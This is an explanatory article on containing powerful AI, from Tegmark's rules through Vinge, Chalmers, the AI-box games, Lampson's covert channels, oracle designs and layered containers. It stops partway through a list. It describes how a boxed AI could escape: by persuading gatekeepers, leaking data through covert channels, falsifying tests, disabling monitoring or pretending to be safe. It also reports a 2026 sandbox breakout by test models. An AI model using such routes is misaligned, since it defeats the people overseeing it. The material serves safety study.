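# Early advice on containing powerful AI: no internet connection, and access only for vetted users

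## What the early advice was and why it was given

In AI research, containment means keeping an AI system from affecting or exchanging information with the outside world except through approved channels. Older texts call it "confinement" or "boxing". Long before today's chatbots existed, researchers were discussing how to contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Their practical advice was essentially to keep it off the internet and let only a few trusted people interact with it.

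A compact version of the advice comes from Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay that TIME magazine published on 25 April of that year. Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a six-month pause in training models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4. The essay condenses what Tegmark calls the conventional past wisdom on avoiding an "intelligence explosion" into a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI, with a reason beside each item:

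- Don't teach it to code, because coding "facilitates recursive self-improvement". A program that can write programs can help to write its own successor.
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn the minimum it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power.
- Don't give it a public API. An API (application programming interface) is a channel through which other people's software can send requests to the AI and get answers back. Without a public one, "nefarious actors" cannot build the AI into their own code.
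- Don't start an arms race, because a race rewards speed of development over safety.

Tegmark takes the idea of an intelligence explosion from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about it in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Tegmark adds that as fewer humans remain in the loop, the time between doublings could shrink from the years that human research takes to weeks or hours. If so, people would have little time to notice and correct a mistake, which is why the precautions on the list all come before the explosion. Good also added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a problem that kept coming up in later discussions of containment.

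The internet and API items are the ones about containment, while coding and arms races are large subjects of their own. The internet item limits what the system can reach, such as networks, websites and other machines, and the API item limits who can reach the system. A developer can apply either control without the other. For example, a company that gives a web-browsing AI to only six of its own engineers has restricted who can use it but still allows it wide reach. A model that anyone may download has no limit on its users, even when it runs on a laptop with the wireless switched off and can't reach other machines.

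The item on Tegmark's list against offering an API is also narrower than the older idea of limiting access to a few trusted people. A company could refuse to offer an API and still open a chat page to the public. This would comply with the list as written and make automated abuse harder, but people could use the system without being vetted.

### What there is to contain

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines a model, the core of an AI product, as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. During this learning, called training, developers feed the program an enormous number of examples. Whenever the program makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units. These strengths are numbers called weights.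 A finished model is therefore, to a good approximation, a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main stage of training a model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Copying the resulting weights takes far less effort, so who holds them matters a great deal for containment. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep them on their own computers and let customers send requests through an API.

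A bare model only turns inputs into outputs. Companies build systems around models, and much of what an AI can reach depends on that software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. An agent is a system that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a memory and the ability to run code. One popular agent, Manus, can search the web, develop software and make purchases online. The people who gave the early advice about reach would have been alarmed by a model that could control a browser and use somebody's credit card, but not by the same model connected only to a plain text box.

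Engineers have two basic ways to contain a program. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which the program runs without free access to the rest of the machine or the network. An air gap means that a computer has no network connection, wired or wireless, to any other. Sandboxes are convenient and common, but they are usually made of software, which has flaws that a capable program might find. An air gap leaves much less to exploit but cuts the system off from nearly everything that would make it useful.

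### Four meanings of "connected to the internet"

The advice not to connect a powerful AI to the internet covers at least four different arrangements, and a system can have some of them without the others.

- **Training on web text.** The datasets behind leading models contain examples from across the internet. A model trained this way has absorbed a good deal of what people have written about one another, and it keeps that knowledge on a machine with no network at all.
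- **Reading live pages.** The system fetches current web pages while it works, so it can use information that did not exist when training ended.
- **Acting on websites.** The system fills in forms, posts messages, buys things or downloads and runs files.
- **Running on networked computers.** The machine that holds the weights has a network connection, whether or not anyone gave the model a tool for using it. A model that a company serves to the public over the internet has at least this kind of connection.

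Tegmark's own reason for the rule was that the system should not learn how to manipulate people or gain power. This concern about what the system knows is a reason to avoid training it on web text as well as letting it read live pages, and disconnecting the computer after training would not address it. Twelve days before the essay appeared, Tegmark had given the podcaster Lex Fridman a different explanation, in an episode that Fridman (2023) titled *The Case for Halting AI Development*. In a clip from the conversation, Tegmark and Fridman's *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, the danger is that an AI could visit websites, download things on its own and talk to people, which is mostly a concern about what the system does. The two explanations are compatible but call for different precautions.

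The boundary between reading and acting is also less firm than the list above suggests, since even fetching a page sends a request to somebody else's server. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described a case in which OpenAI's agents were given supposedly controlled web access, apparently for a research benchmark. Whoever set up that access presumably thought the agents would only read pages, but they found that they could edit public wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there to collaborate on the task.

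### Three dangers

The danger most people associate with a sealed machine is that it will escape or copy itself elsewhere. Tegmark's argument for expecting this is that a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal, even without malice or consciousness, would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal. He told Fridman that an AI short of hardware could rent more in the cloud and pay for it by selling services. Limiting what the system can reach addresses this danger, since a program with no route to another computer cannot copy itself there.

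The argument was hypothetical for years, until two OpenAI models under test broke out of a sandbox that denied them internet access and attacked another AI company in July 2026, as Schneier (2026) recounts in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards to measure their abilities, and that the models hacked real systems while trying to complete the test. The incident is therefore strong evidence that sandboxes fail, but weaker evidence about self-preservation. It also does not meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario, but it dates from February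 and rests on evidence published before December 2025.

An AI that can talk to people can try to manipulate them even without an internet connection. Tegmark credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the advice never to teach an AI about human psychology. Under this advice, an AI could learn how to cure cancer but should not see Daniel Kahneman's book on cognitive biases. A system skilled at persuasion might escape by talking its keepers into lifting their precautions.

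Tegmark cites social media as evidence. Its recommendation algorithms learned that making people angry keeps them looking at the screen, which is a fair example of a fairly simple system learning to manipulate people without anyone intending harm. But those algorithms learned from hundreds of millions of people, and a contained AI that talked to five researchers would have far less data. The example therefore supports restricting contact at least as much as it supports restricting knowledge. Both controls help, since limits on reach keep the system from material about people and from strangers online, and limits on access reduce the number of people it can practise on. Neither removes the gatekeeper, the person who decides what a contained system may receive, send or be connected to. That person can be persuaded like anyone else. The writer Vernor Vinge and the philosopher David Chalmers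 had both raised such doubts well before 2023.

The third danger is misuse. A criminal with access to a capable AI can do harm even if the system has no goals of its own and never leaves the developer's computers. The natural response is to restrict who can use the system, which is why AI companies now have programmes to check users before unlocking riskier abilities.

This danger has the most evidence behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are using general-purpose AI in their operations. It also records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. By July 2026 Bengio and colleagues were describing steep growth in misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. They also estimate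 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. If so, a developer who restricts access to a new ability may only delay others from getting it by months, since vetting can do little about a model whose weights are public. That could still be enough time to patch the software that the ability threatens.

### Tegmark's charge

After setting out the four rules, Tegmark wrote that industry had violated all of them and had so proved that it could not regulate itself. He said that the heads of the AI companies meant well, but that commercial and geopolitical pressure made it hard for them to slow down, and that no company could pause alone.

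The charge is hard to dispute as a description of events. The actor George Takei went through it item by item a little later in *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI*. Chatbots were writing code, OpenAI had linked ChatGPT to the web in March 2023, Shopify, Snapchat and Duolingo had built the technology into their products, and Google and Baidu had released rivals. It is less clear whether all this amounted to ignoring settled advice.

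Tegmark cites no source for the list in TIME. On the podcast, the warnings about code and the internet come from "a lot of safety researchers" over many years. But Tegmark and Fridman also laugh about a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. People used to tell Yudkowsky that the worry was silly, because developers with a powerful AI would obviously keep it in a box and never connect it to the internet. By that account, the box was partly a reassurance from sceptics, who expected developers to use one without anyone campaigning for it.

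The list applies to "powerful AI", which raises the question of when its rules take effect. Tegmark told Fridman that GPT-4 was not itself terrifying and called it a baby technology. Fridman raised the policy of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which was to release often and openly while systems are weak, learn from what happens, and halt when signs of human-level ability appear. Under that policy, connecting a weak model to the internet is allowed and may reveal problems while they are still easy to fix. Tegmark's case against waiting is mostly that time may be short. The essay cites a forecast that superintelligence would probably follow within a year of AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and Tegmark thought competition was already pushing companies to move faster than their leaders found comfortable. Stopping later works only if someone can recognise the right moment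 and is then able to stop. Stopping early would mean losing useful products and lessons, which Tegmark's list does not account for.

Tegmark and Russell both sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus. In it, Bengio and colleagues recommend research on sandboxing agents, and the first of their ten principles is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The list does not include keeping agents off the internet. But the principles are for products that companies already sell, so they don't show what the same people would advise for a superintelligence.

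## Whether a sealed machine would stay sealed

Even if developers did confine a powerful AI to a sealed machine, as sceptics once expected them to, it might still get out. Writers had argued over whether it could for decades before anyone had a system powerful enough to be worth confining.

The usual starting point is K. Eric Drexler, an engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) is about building machines molecule by molecule. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge credited Drexler with the view that "rules or physical confinement" could restrain superhuman machines, so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge thought this would fail. *Engines of Creation* only partly supports his account of Drexler's view.

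### What the 1986 book seals in

Drexler wanted to seal in replicating assemblers, molecular devices that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. One escaped replicator of the wrong kind might multiply until it destroyed the living world. Chapter 11 therefore proposes keeping early assemblers behind multiple walls or in laboratories in space. Everyone else would use a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a work space no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors would surround the work space, and any attempt to break through them would set off a charge that burned the contents. The laboratory would let out information but no hardware. After a public review of a design's safety, machines outside the laboratory could build it.

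Drexler thought containing simple replicators would be fairly easy because they have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. He called keeping assemblers from thieves "a different and greater problem", since thieves can think. He also wrote that no fixed wall would withstand large-scale, organised malice. His reasons for trusting the walls therefore don't apply to an AI that might try to get out.

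For AI he relied on redundancy. Just as a bridge with spare cables survives when one breaks, an AI could contain many parts that propose actions and many that criticise them, including some that reject ideas on ethical grounds. Whole AI systems would also check one another, like the branches of a government. In an endnote he adds that not every system has to be trustworthy, as long as some are and they help people plan precautions against the rest. The advanced AI he imagines in chapter 5 is heavily connected rather than sealed. It is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, with optical fibres carrying as much data as a million television channels to other AI systems, to simulators and to assemblers that build its designs for testing.

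The "rules" that Vinge mentions therefore have some basis in the book, in the parts that work like a conscience. Physical confinement of the AI is much harder to find. The closest match is a plan to have human engineers and automated engineering systems compete at designing replicators, and defences against them, inside sealed laboratories. This plan confines the designs but not the designers. It fits the phrase about examining results before using them, and Vinge may have had it in mind. *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, drops "rules" from the sentence and credits Drexler only with confinement, which has less support in the book.

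Mutual checking can fail if the systems share flaws. Drexler acknowledged that redundancy in any machine works best when the parts are truly independent, and that a dozen spares are no help if they share a fatal design error. AI systems that companies build by similar methods from similar data may well share errors. If they can communicate, they might also cooperate against the people relying on them.

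### A captive that thinks a million times faster

Vinge responded to the idea of physical confinement with a thought experiment. A person is locked in their house with only limited data access to the outside, and their masters think a million times more slowly than they do. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the person could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

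A captive that thinks a million times faster than its keepers does five years of thinking in a little over two and a half minutes of their time. If the keepers take a fifteen-minute break, it has 28 years to think, and in an eight-hour working day it has about 900. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would still give it more than 50,000 years of thinking.

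The factor of a million matches an estimate in Drexler's book. Nerve signals travel at under a hundred metres per second and electronic signals about a million times faster, so a brain-like electronic device might think about a million times faster than a brain, though he called the comparison crude.

Thinking faster gives the captive more time to plan but no more information. If the masters answer one message an hour, a captive that thinks a million times faster experiences a wait of about 114 years for each answer. After a hundred exchanges, which take the masters about four days, it still knows only what a hundred replies have told it. A narrow channel therefore does slow down the part of an escape that depends on learning about the masters. The masters could also slow down the captive itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, pointed out that people could slow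 down a simulation whose inhabitants worried them. At a millionth of its full speed, Vinge's captive would think no faster than its masters, though it would also lose much of its usefulness.

Vinge himself thought speed alone had limits. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and contrasted it with a "strong" kind that would also think in better ways. A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years of dog time might never reach a single human insight. By the same reasoning, a fast human-like mind could find only the ways out that a human could eventually find. Those could still be enough to escape a box made of software, because human attackers regularly find flaws in software.

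### The cost of safe rules

The other half of the supposed proposal was to build rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous version. He took the same view of bans, writing that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation are so great that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

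This is the original competition argument. It concerns rules inside the machine's mind, but it applies just as well to isolating the machine, since a sealed machine is also less useful than a connected one. Tegmark described the same mechanism thirty years later when he complained that commercial and geopolitical pressure had overridden the old precautions.

Drexler had made the point about bans in 1986 and drawn a more hopeful conclusion from it. He argued that local bans would at most let others take the lead, so the democracies should keep a lead large enough to proceed cautiously, because developers who feared losing the race might panic. On that view, the outcome depends on how much ability the safe version gives up and how far ahead the careful developer is. If sealing a system delays a careful developer by three months and the nearest rival is a year behind, the developer can seal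 it and stay ahead. Vinge estimated neither the lost ability nor the lead. His argument also assumes that buyers always prefer the unrestricted machine, which is doubtful when the restriction protects the buyer. Still, his argument assumes less about the technology than the rest of the case against containment.

### Why a perfect seal would be pointless

Chalmers analyzed the argument about confinement more carefully. He distinguished AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and from AI++, his term for superintelligence, which is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Several steps in his argument hold only for AI++.

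In his scheme the box does not replace good values. Even people who had tried to design a benign system would want to verify that it was benign before giving it free access to the world. So he suggested first creating AI in a virtual world, a simulated environment inside a computer, where it could act freely without acting on people. He called the ideal version the "leakproof singularity". In it, the laws of the simulated world would ensure that nothing an inhabitant did could bring about a leak. He then argued that the ideal is out of reach:

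1. A system that has no effect on people is no use to them. At a minimum they must observe it, and when they do, some information leaks out and affects them. A truly leakproof singularity is therefore "impossible, or at least pointless".
2. The creators will presumably keep some means of giving the system more access, such as an internet connection or a robot body, because many of the benefits may lie there. So whether it gets out depends on human decisions.
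3. A system that can talk to those people can try to influence their decision. Chalmers presumed that an AI+ would have many ways to succeed, and thought that an AI++ would find it straightforward.
4. Forbidding conversation is not enough. An AI++ with access to human texts could model human psychology, and then behave inside its own world so that anyone watching would let it out.
5. The keepers must therefore stop information from leaking in as well as out. They should not talk to the system or give it information about people, and they should minimise quirks in the simulated world that might hint that somebody designed it.
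6. An AI++ might find hints that the designers had missed, or devise an exit strategy on the bare possibility that designers exist.

He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave its virtual world would almost certainly manage it.

This condition also covers what information reaches the machine, whereas Vinge's example of a prisoner confined to a house is about what the prisoner sends out. The condition is hard to meet, and a model trained on web text violates it during training.

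Chalmers's argument is weakest in the step from information leaking out to the system getting out. Any useful output leaks some information, but a single yes or no gives the system far less to work with than an hour of conversation, and many outputs can be useful without being rich enough to sway anybody. The argument rules out a perfect seal but leaves open how good an imperfect one could be. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later designed a confinement protocol to improve on such imperfect seals, and other researchers used a proof about computability to study the limits of containment.

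Chalmers himself later described something close to a useful sealed box. In a second article called *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators, he imagined superintelligent beings who run millions of simulated universes at once, leave them unobserved and gather statistics at the end. He wrote that these beings might well devise mechanisms that made such simulations of little danger to them, since the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes. The seal is not perfect, because the statistics are still an output, but they are worth having, so "pointless" is too strong.

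Using the virtual world as a testing ground raises a harder problem. The keepers watch the system to decide whether to release it, which also gives an AI++ an opportunity to get itself released. More watching might reveal more about a weak system, but if the system were strong enough, the keepers couldn't tell whether it was behaving well or only pretending to.

### The case for virtual worlds anyway

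Chalmers nevertheless recommended building AI in virtual worlds. He thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could observe the earlier systems, AI and AI+, without giving them control over anything. Even an imperfect box would almost certainly be safer than building the same systems with physical bodies.

A virtual world would also slow an intelligence explosion, because nothing in it can run faster than the computer that hosts it allows. One way to save computing power is to simulate a simple physical world and run the AI's mind as a separate process. An AI that examined its simulated body would then find no brain, and Chalmers expected such systems to become dualists, believing that mind and body are separate. They would also have trouble improving themselves unless their makers gave them special access to their own thinking. He counted these limits as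 possible advantages, since they would give people time to study the early systems. People could leave systems that turned out badly in isolation, though he thought switching them off might be a form of genocide if they were conscious. If the systems turned out well, people could remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later access to the physical world and to their own code.

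He condensed his advice into seven maxims:

1. **Human-based AI first, if possible.** Systems that start from enhanced or emulated human brains would probably share basic human values.
2. **Human-friendly values, if not.** Other systems should value such things as human survival and well-being.
3. **The first AIs should object to creating successors.** People could then study each generation before the next one appeared.
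4. **Go slow.**
5. **Create AI in virtual worlds.**
6. **No "red pills".** In the film *The Matrix*, taking a red pill lets people leave a simulated world. The designers should include nothing of the kind.
7. **Minimise input.** The system should receive as little information as possible about people and about its own design.

Only the last three items on the list are about containment, and none of them covers vetted users. The list is meant to guard against a machine with the wrong values more than against criminals using one. Chalmers also doubted that anyone would be in a position to impose such constraints. He wrote that where financial, intellectual or military competition drives the work, it may tend to lead people to ignore the constraints.

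### The AI-box games

The arguments above are about machines that did not exist, but Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to get some evidence with people. When someone told him that no words could make them release a contained AI, he offered to play the AI himself. In the game, as his 2002 web page describes it, two people talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, one as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, who alone can let it out. If the gatekeeper does not let it out, the person playing the AI pays a small sum.

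He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake and David McFadzean in July with $20. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported that both had let him out. People then offered thousands of dollars for a game, and he played three more. He won one and lost two, which brought the total to three releases in five games. He then stopped, writing that he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

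The players had agreed on only two rules for the 2002 games, secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards and said he had kept to it voluntarily in both games. Under the protocol, the AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and willingly. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking until the time is up.

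Neither player may reveal what happened, except by mutual consent. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read a transcript would say they would never have fallen for it. This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking what persuaded the gatekeepers, or whether the same thing would work on someone else. A member of the mailing list where he announced the protocol called the idea ridiculous and asked what such games would prove, since the AI player might lie even about accepting the rules. Yudkowsky replied in July 2002 that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the protocol and is the one who must announce the release.

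The five games bear on the claim that no human-level mind could talk a determined person into opening the box, because one honest counterexample would refute it and the two gatekeepers of 2002 had been confident beforehand. The games are weak evidence of how often it would happen. Even if they were a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were far from random, since Yudkowsky chose his early opponents for their confidence, and the later ones seemed to him merely curious. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have played since, and one published an account titled *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, but a surprising defeat is more likely to get written up than a game in which the gatekeeper refuses for two hours.

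The game also differs from the real situation in ways that could make escape either more or less likely. A real gatekeeper would believe that lives depended on the answer, while someone playing the gatekeeper risks a few dollars and some pride. But the person playing the AI is only human, has a couple of hours and cannot offer anything real, while an actual AI might have months and something valuable to give.

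The protocol also counts only a willing release as an escape. A gatekeeper doesn't lose by accepting a blueprint for a dangerous device, or by granting "input-only" internet access that can send requests for web pages, though Yudkowsky noted that a real AI could obviously use either to get loose. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used supposedly controlled web access to edit public wikis, exploiting the kind of opening he had excluded from the protocol in 2002.

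He suggested several variants for others to try, including a committee of gatekeepers who must all agree. This applies Drexler's idea of redundancy to people. If each gatekeeper independently gave in 60% of the time, three would all give in about 22% of the time and five about 8%. But whatever persuades one member may persuade the rest, in which case the extra members add much less protection.

### Which steps need a superintelligence

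Yudkowsky's page opens with a dialogue in which the opponent of boxing concedes that a sealed machine "might work if you were talking about dumber-than-human AI". Chalmers made a similar concession about early systems. Both therefore allowed that the old advice might work while a system is still weak, though some of their objections may already apply then.

Competition could lead developers to unseal even a system that is not superhuman, as long as the product is more useful without its restrictions. Useful output is a leak whatever the system's ability, though a weak system's leak may be harmless. A system might not have to be superhuman to persuade its keepers to release it, either. If the reports of the games are accurate, a human of ordinary speed with a text channel can sometimes do so. An AI++ would be needed to persuade practically anyone, or to persuade through behaviour alone, without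 a word to the keepers. It would also be needed to deduce the existence of designers from quirks in a simulated world.

AI systems have turned out to need less intelligence to escape by technical means than the philosophical argument might suggest. Chalmers largely set this kind of escape aside by imagining a world whose laws allow no leak, and he thought the danger lay with the people outside. But real sandboxes have bugs. The OpenAI models that broke out of one in July 2026 were not superintelligent, and they didn't need a gatekeeper to let them out. That is evidence against trusting a software box even for fairly early systems. It is weaker evidence against the virtual worlds Chalmers recommended, because a sandbox for testing hacking skills has to give a model real tools and real software to attack, and his maxims would have withheld both.

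If a box is most useful while systems are weak, the people running it need to know when that period is ending. Chalmers tentatively suggested in a footnote that the time to decide what to do with the systems is when they "start to design systems as intelligent as they are". An intelligence explosion would not have got far by then, and people outside the box might still be able to trust what they saw.

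## Proposed designs and their limits

Vinge and Chalmers gave reasons to doubt that a confined AI would stay confined, but neither designed a confinement system in detail. Researchers who did often started from a three-page note on computer security that was not about superintelligence.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In the early 1970s, people who shared a large computer might run programs that strangers had written. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could stop such a program from passing their data to its owner. A tax program, for instance, needs the customer's income but shouldn't report it to the program's author. Lampson worried about leaks because they usually leave no trace, whereas wrong answers at least give the customer evidence of a problem.

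His starting condition is that a confined program must have no memory from one run to the next, or it could collect data now and hand it over later. He then gave four rules:

1. **Total isolation.** The program calls no other program.
2. **Transitivity.** If the program does call another one that the customer doesn't trust, the same confinement applies to that one.
3. **Masking.** The customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels.
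4. **Enforcement.** The supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs other programs, makes sure that the covert channels carry only what the customer specified.

Total isolation would be enough, but Lampson called it "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. The other three rules are a workable substitute.

A covert channel is a path that leaks information but was not designed to carry it. In Lampson's example, a program sends a message by alternating between heavy and light work, which changes the speed of the whole computer in a pattern another program can detect. The supervisor can obscure the pattern by slowing the program or adding meaningless disk activity. Lampson warned that this might be expensive, and that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might prefer to limit how much information a covert channel can carry.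 He also doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every covert channel in even a moderately complex system.

AI researchers borrowed Lampson's framework for a different threat. Lampson was concerned with a program that leaks data to a third party, and he didn't count the answer it gives the customer as a leak. A superintelligence's answer is itself a danger, because it might mislead or manipulate whoever reads it. Lampson's rules don't try to prevent a program from failing to perform as advertised, a problem for which he saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program.

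### Yampolskiy's safe questions

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied Lampson's terms to Chalmers's leakproof virtual world. He defined the AI confinement problem as restricting an AI to an environment where it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the confinement authority has approved the exchange. Most of the difficulty is then in deciding what to approve.

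His protocol ranks levels of communication by how much information they let through, and adds several restrictions to the narrow ones. People supervise, maintain and question the AI only through unintelligent programs that have no option to release it. They ask it only "safe questions", which have restricted answers and which a human could eventually answer without help. A group of experts can review each question before the AI receives it.

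Yampolskiy's example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. If exactly one works and the scientist picks at random, finding it takes three or six years, an average of four and a half. An AI that names the right one saves a year and a half on average. Its answer is a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. With eight candidates, the answer takes three bits and saves an average of ten and a half years. On these numbers, the imperfect kind of seal that Chalmers's argument did not rule out could be very useful.

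People have to find the candidates first, which is often most of the work. They also have to judge correctly that every candidate is acceptable, since one bit is enough for the AI to pick a harmful one. A run of good answers would tempt them to ask for more than one bit at a time. The intermediary programs can't release the AI unless the people who wrote them change the code.

Yampolskiy didn't expect the protocol to hold indefinitely. In *The AI containment problem*, a later version of the argument for general readers, he considers long-term confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he described it as generally agreed that methods of limiting what an AI can do are "at best temporary safety measures".

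### Oracles, and two kinds of box

An oracle AI is a contained AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea at length in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, concedes that a box alone wouldn't make a superintelligent oracle safe, then asks why anyone should bother with one.

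People with very different values could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a freely acting AI to have their own values, but all of them would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. This makes the goal much simpler to specify, though still not simple, because an AI can follow a rule about staying in a box only if it understands space, time and its own physical location the way its makers do.

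Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides boxing into physical and informational containment. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises his scheme, in which boxing limits the sensors and actuators through which an AI perceives and acts. Boxing is one of four kinds of capability control. The others are incentives that people administer, "stunting" the AI with inferior hardware or data, and tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. Bostrom contrasts these with motivation selection, which tries to give the AI goals that don't need controlling.

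The oracle paper makes much the same division. On the physical side, it recommends "dumb" precautions, such as a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) inside a concrete bunker. An AI might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it can't break through a wall. The oracle should also have little or no control over anything with moving parts, in case it uses them to manufacture things.

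To limit information flow, the paper suggests resetting the oracle after each run, which is close to Lampson's ban on memory, and restricting its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer then carries at most about 1.6 bits, so five hundred answers carry about as much as a hundred typed characters. Letting the oracle give a probability to three significant figures raises the limit to about ten bits per answer, although people may then need fewer follow-up questions. In either format, the oracle can still steer people through the content of its answers, for example by consistently favouring one line of research.

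The paper presents restricting the oracle's input as less promising. The oracle can learn something about people from any question they ask, and they can't work out how much a far better reasoner would infer. This is a problem for Chalmers's maxim of minimising input, because people can reduce the information they give the system without knowing whether they have reduced it enough.

### The people who may ask

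Even a well-built oracle has to communicate with people, and the oracle paper describes persuasion as the AI's most dangerous tool. It compares the AI to a committee of extremely smart and convincing people working at high speed. An honest gatekeeper could still be persuaded, because the oracle can offer an altruist a world without poverty or disease. It could also exploit rivalries within the organisation.

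The paper therefore adds checks that don't depend on anyone's strength of character. Testers could ask only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, and verify a random sample of the answers. They must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it can't behave well only on the questions it expects them to check. If all of a thousand sampled answers are correct, the testers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, however many questions they asked. Over a million answers, that would still allow up to about 3,000 errors, and a single well-placed lie could be enough to cause harm. The testers might also put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, since a lie would work only if they all told the same one.

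*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) gives more detailed rules for the staff. No single person may have the authority to release the AI, and a group should discuss any communication with it. The operators' personal information should be protected, and each operator should have a supervisor. Delays should give everyone time to think before acting on the AI's output. Operators should also follow written procedures and carry no unauthorised disks in or out. Turchin also proposes having a simpler AI monitor them for drowsiness or changes in their emotions.

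He compares this arrangement to a cockpit, where pilots make several mistakes an hour but a second pilot catches them, so accidents are very rare. The comparison is rather generous, because pilots' mistakes are mostly unintentional and no one is trying to make both pilots err at once.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy want to keep the AI from communicating with untrained staff. They also suggest that an alarm system may have to censor its reports, because a full account of what the AI did could pass on a message from the AI.

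Nearly all of these precautions protect the people asking questions from the AI. The oracle paper mentions that owners might use an oracle selfishly or destructively, but its control methods are aimed at the oracle.

### A container for testing

James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy had introduced their approach a year earlier in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at a roughly human level on most cognitive tasks. The three agreed with Vinge that containment would fail in the long run, and saw it as a tool for developers to use while testing whether an AI had more durable safety properties. One such property is corrigibility, which means that the AI helps its makers find and fix its bugs, or at least doesn't resist them. An AI that passed the tests wouldn't need containment, but they thought developers were very unlikely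 to build such an AI on the first try.

For this purpose, a container must keep the AI off other computers and also stop it from falsifying its test results, disabling the monitoring or leaving dormant copies of itself in the hardware. An air gap helps only with the first requirement. Babcock and colleagues therefore combine several different kinds of mechanism with intrusion detection, so that a flaw in one doesn't compromise the whole system. They call this "graceful degradation". Every major sandboxing product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think that any would ever withstand a smarter-than-human attacker.

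The guidelines distinguish light, medium and heavy containment. Heavy containment would keep the AI from sending any message complex enough to manipulate someone. In Turchin's reading, light containment is for limited AIs and heavy containment is for superintelligence, but most sensible researchers settle for something in the middle because their resources are limited.

Babcock and colleagues acknowledged that a container might not work with the tools AI researchers use, or might be so annoying to set up that someone would break a critical safeguard to get around a limitation. A strict design that researchers bypass could protect them less than a looser one they actually use. For that reason, Babcock and colleagues proposed developing containers together with AI researchers.

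Testing is also circular, as the 2016 paper acknowledges, because the tests that would show whether an AI is safe to test may be unsafe themselves.

### Layers borrowed from nuclear power

Turchin collected more than fifty containment ideas and arranged them like the defences of a nuclear power station. In this comparison, the runaway chain reaction is an AI that keeps improving itself. There are four levels:

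1. **Safe design.** The AI's goals and architecture make dangerous behaviour less likely from the start.
2. **Monitoring and limits.** Automatic circuit breakers stop the AI if it tries to improve itself without permission, or if it shows signs of a "treacherous turn", the moment when it decides to act against its owners.
3. **Isolation.** This is the box in the ordinary sense.
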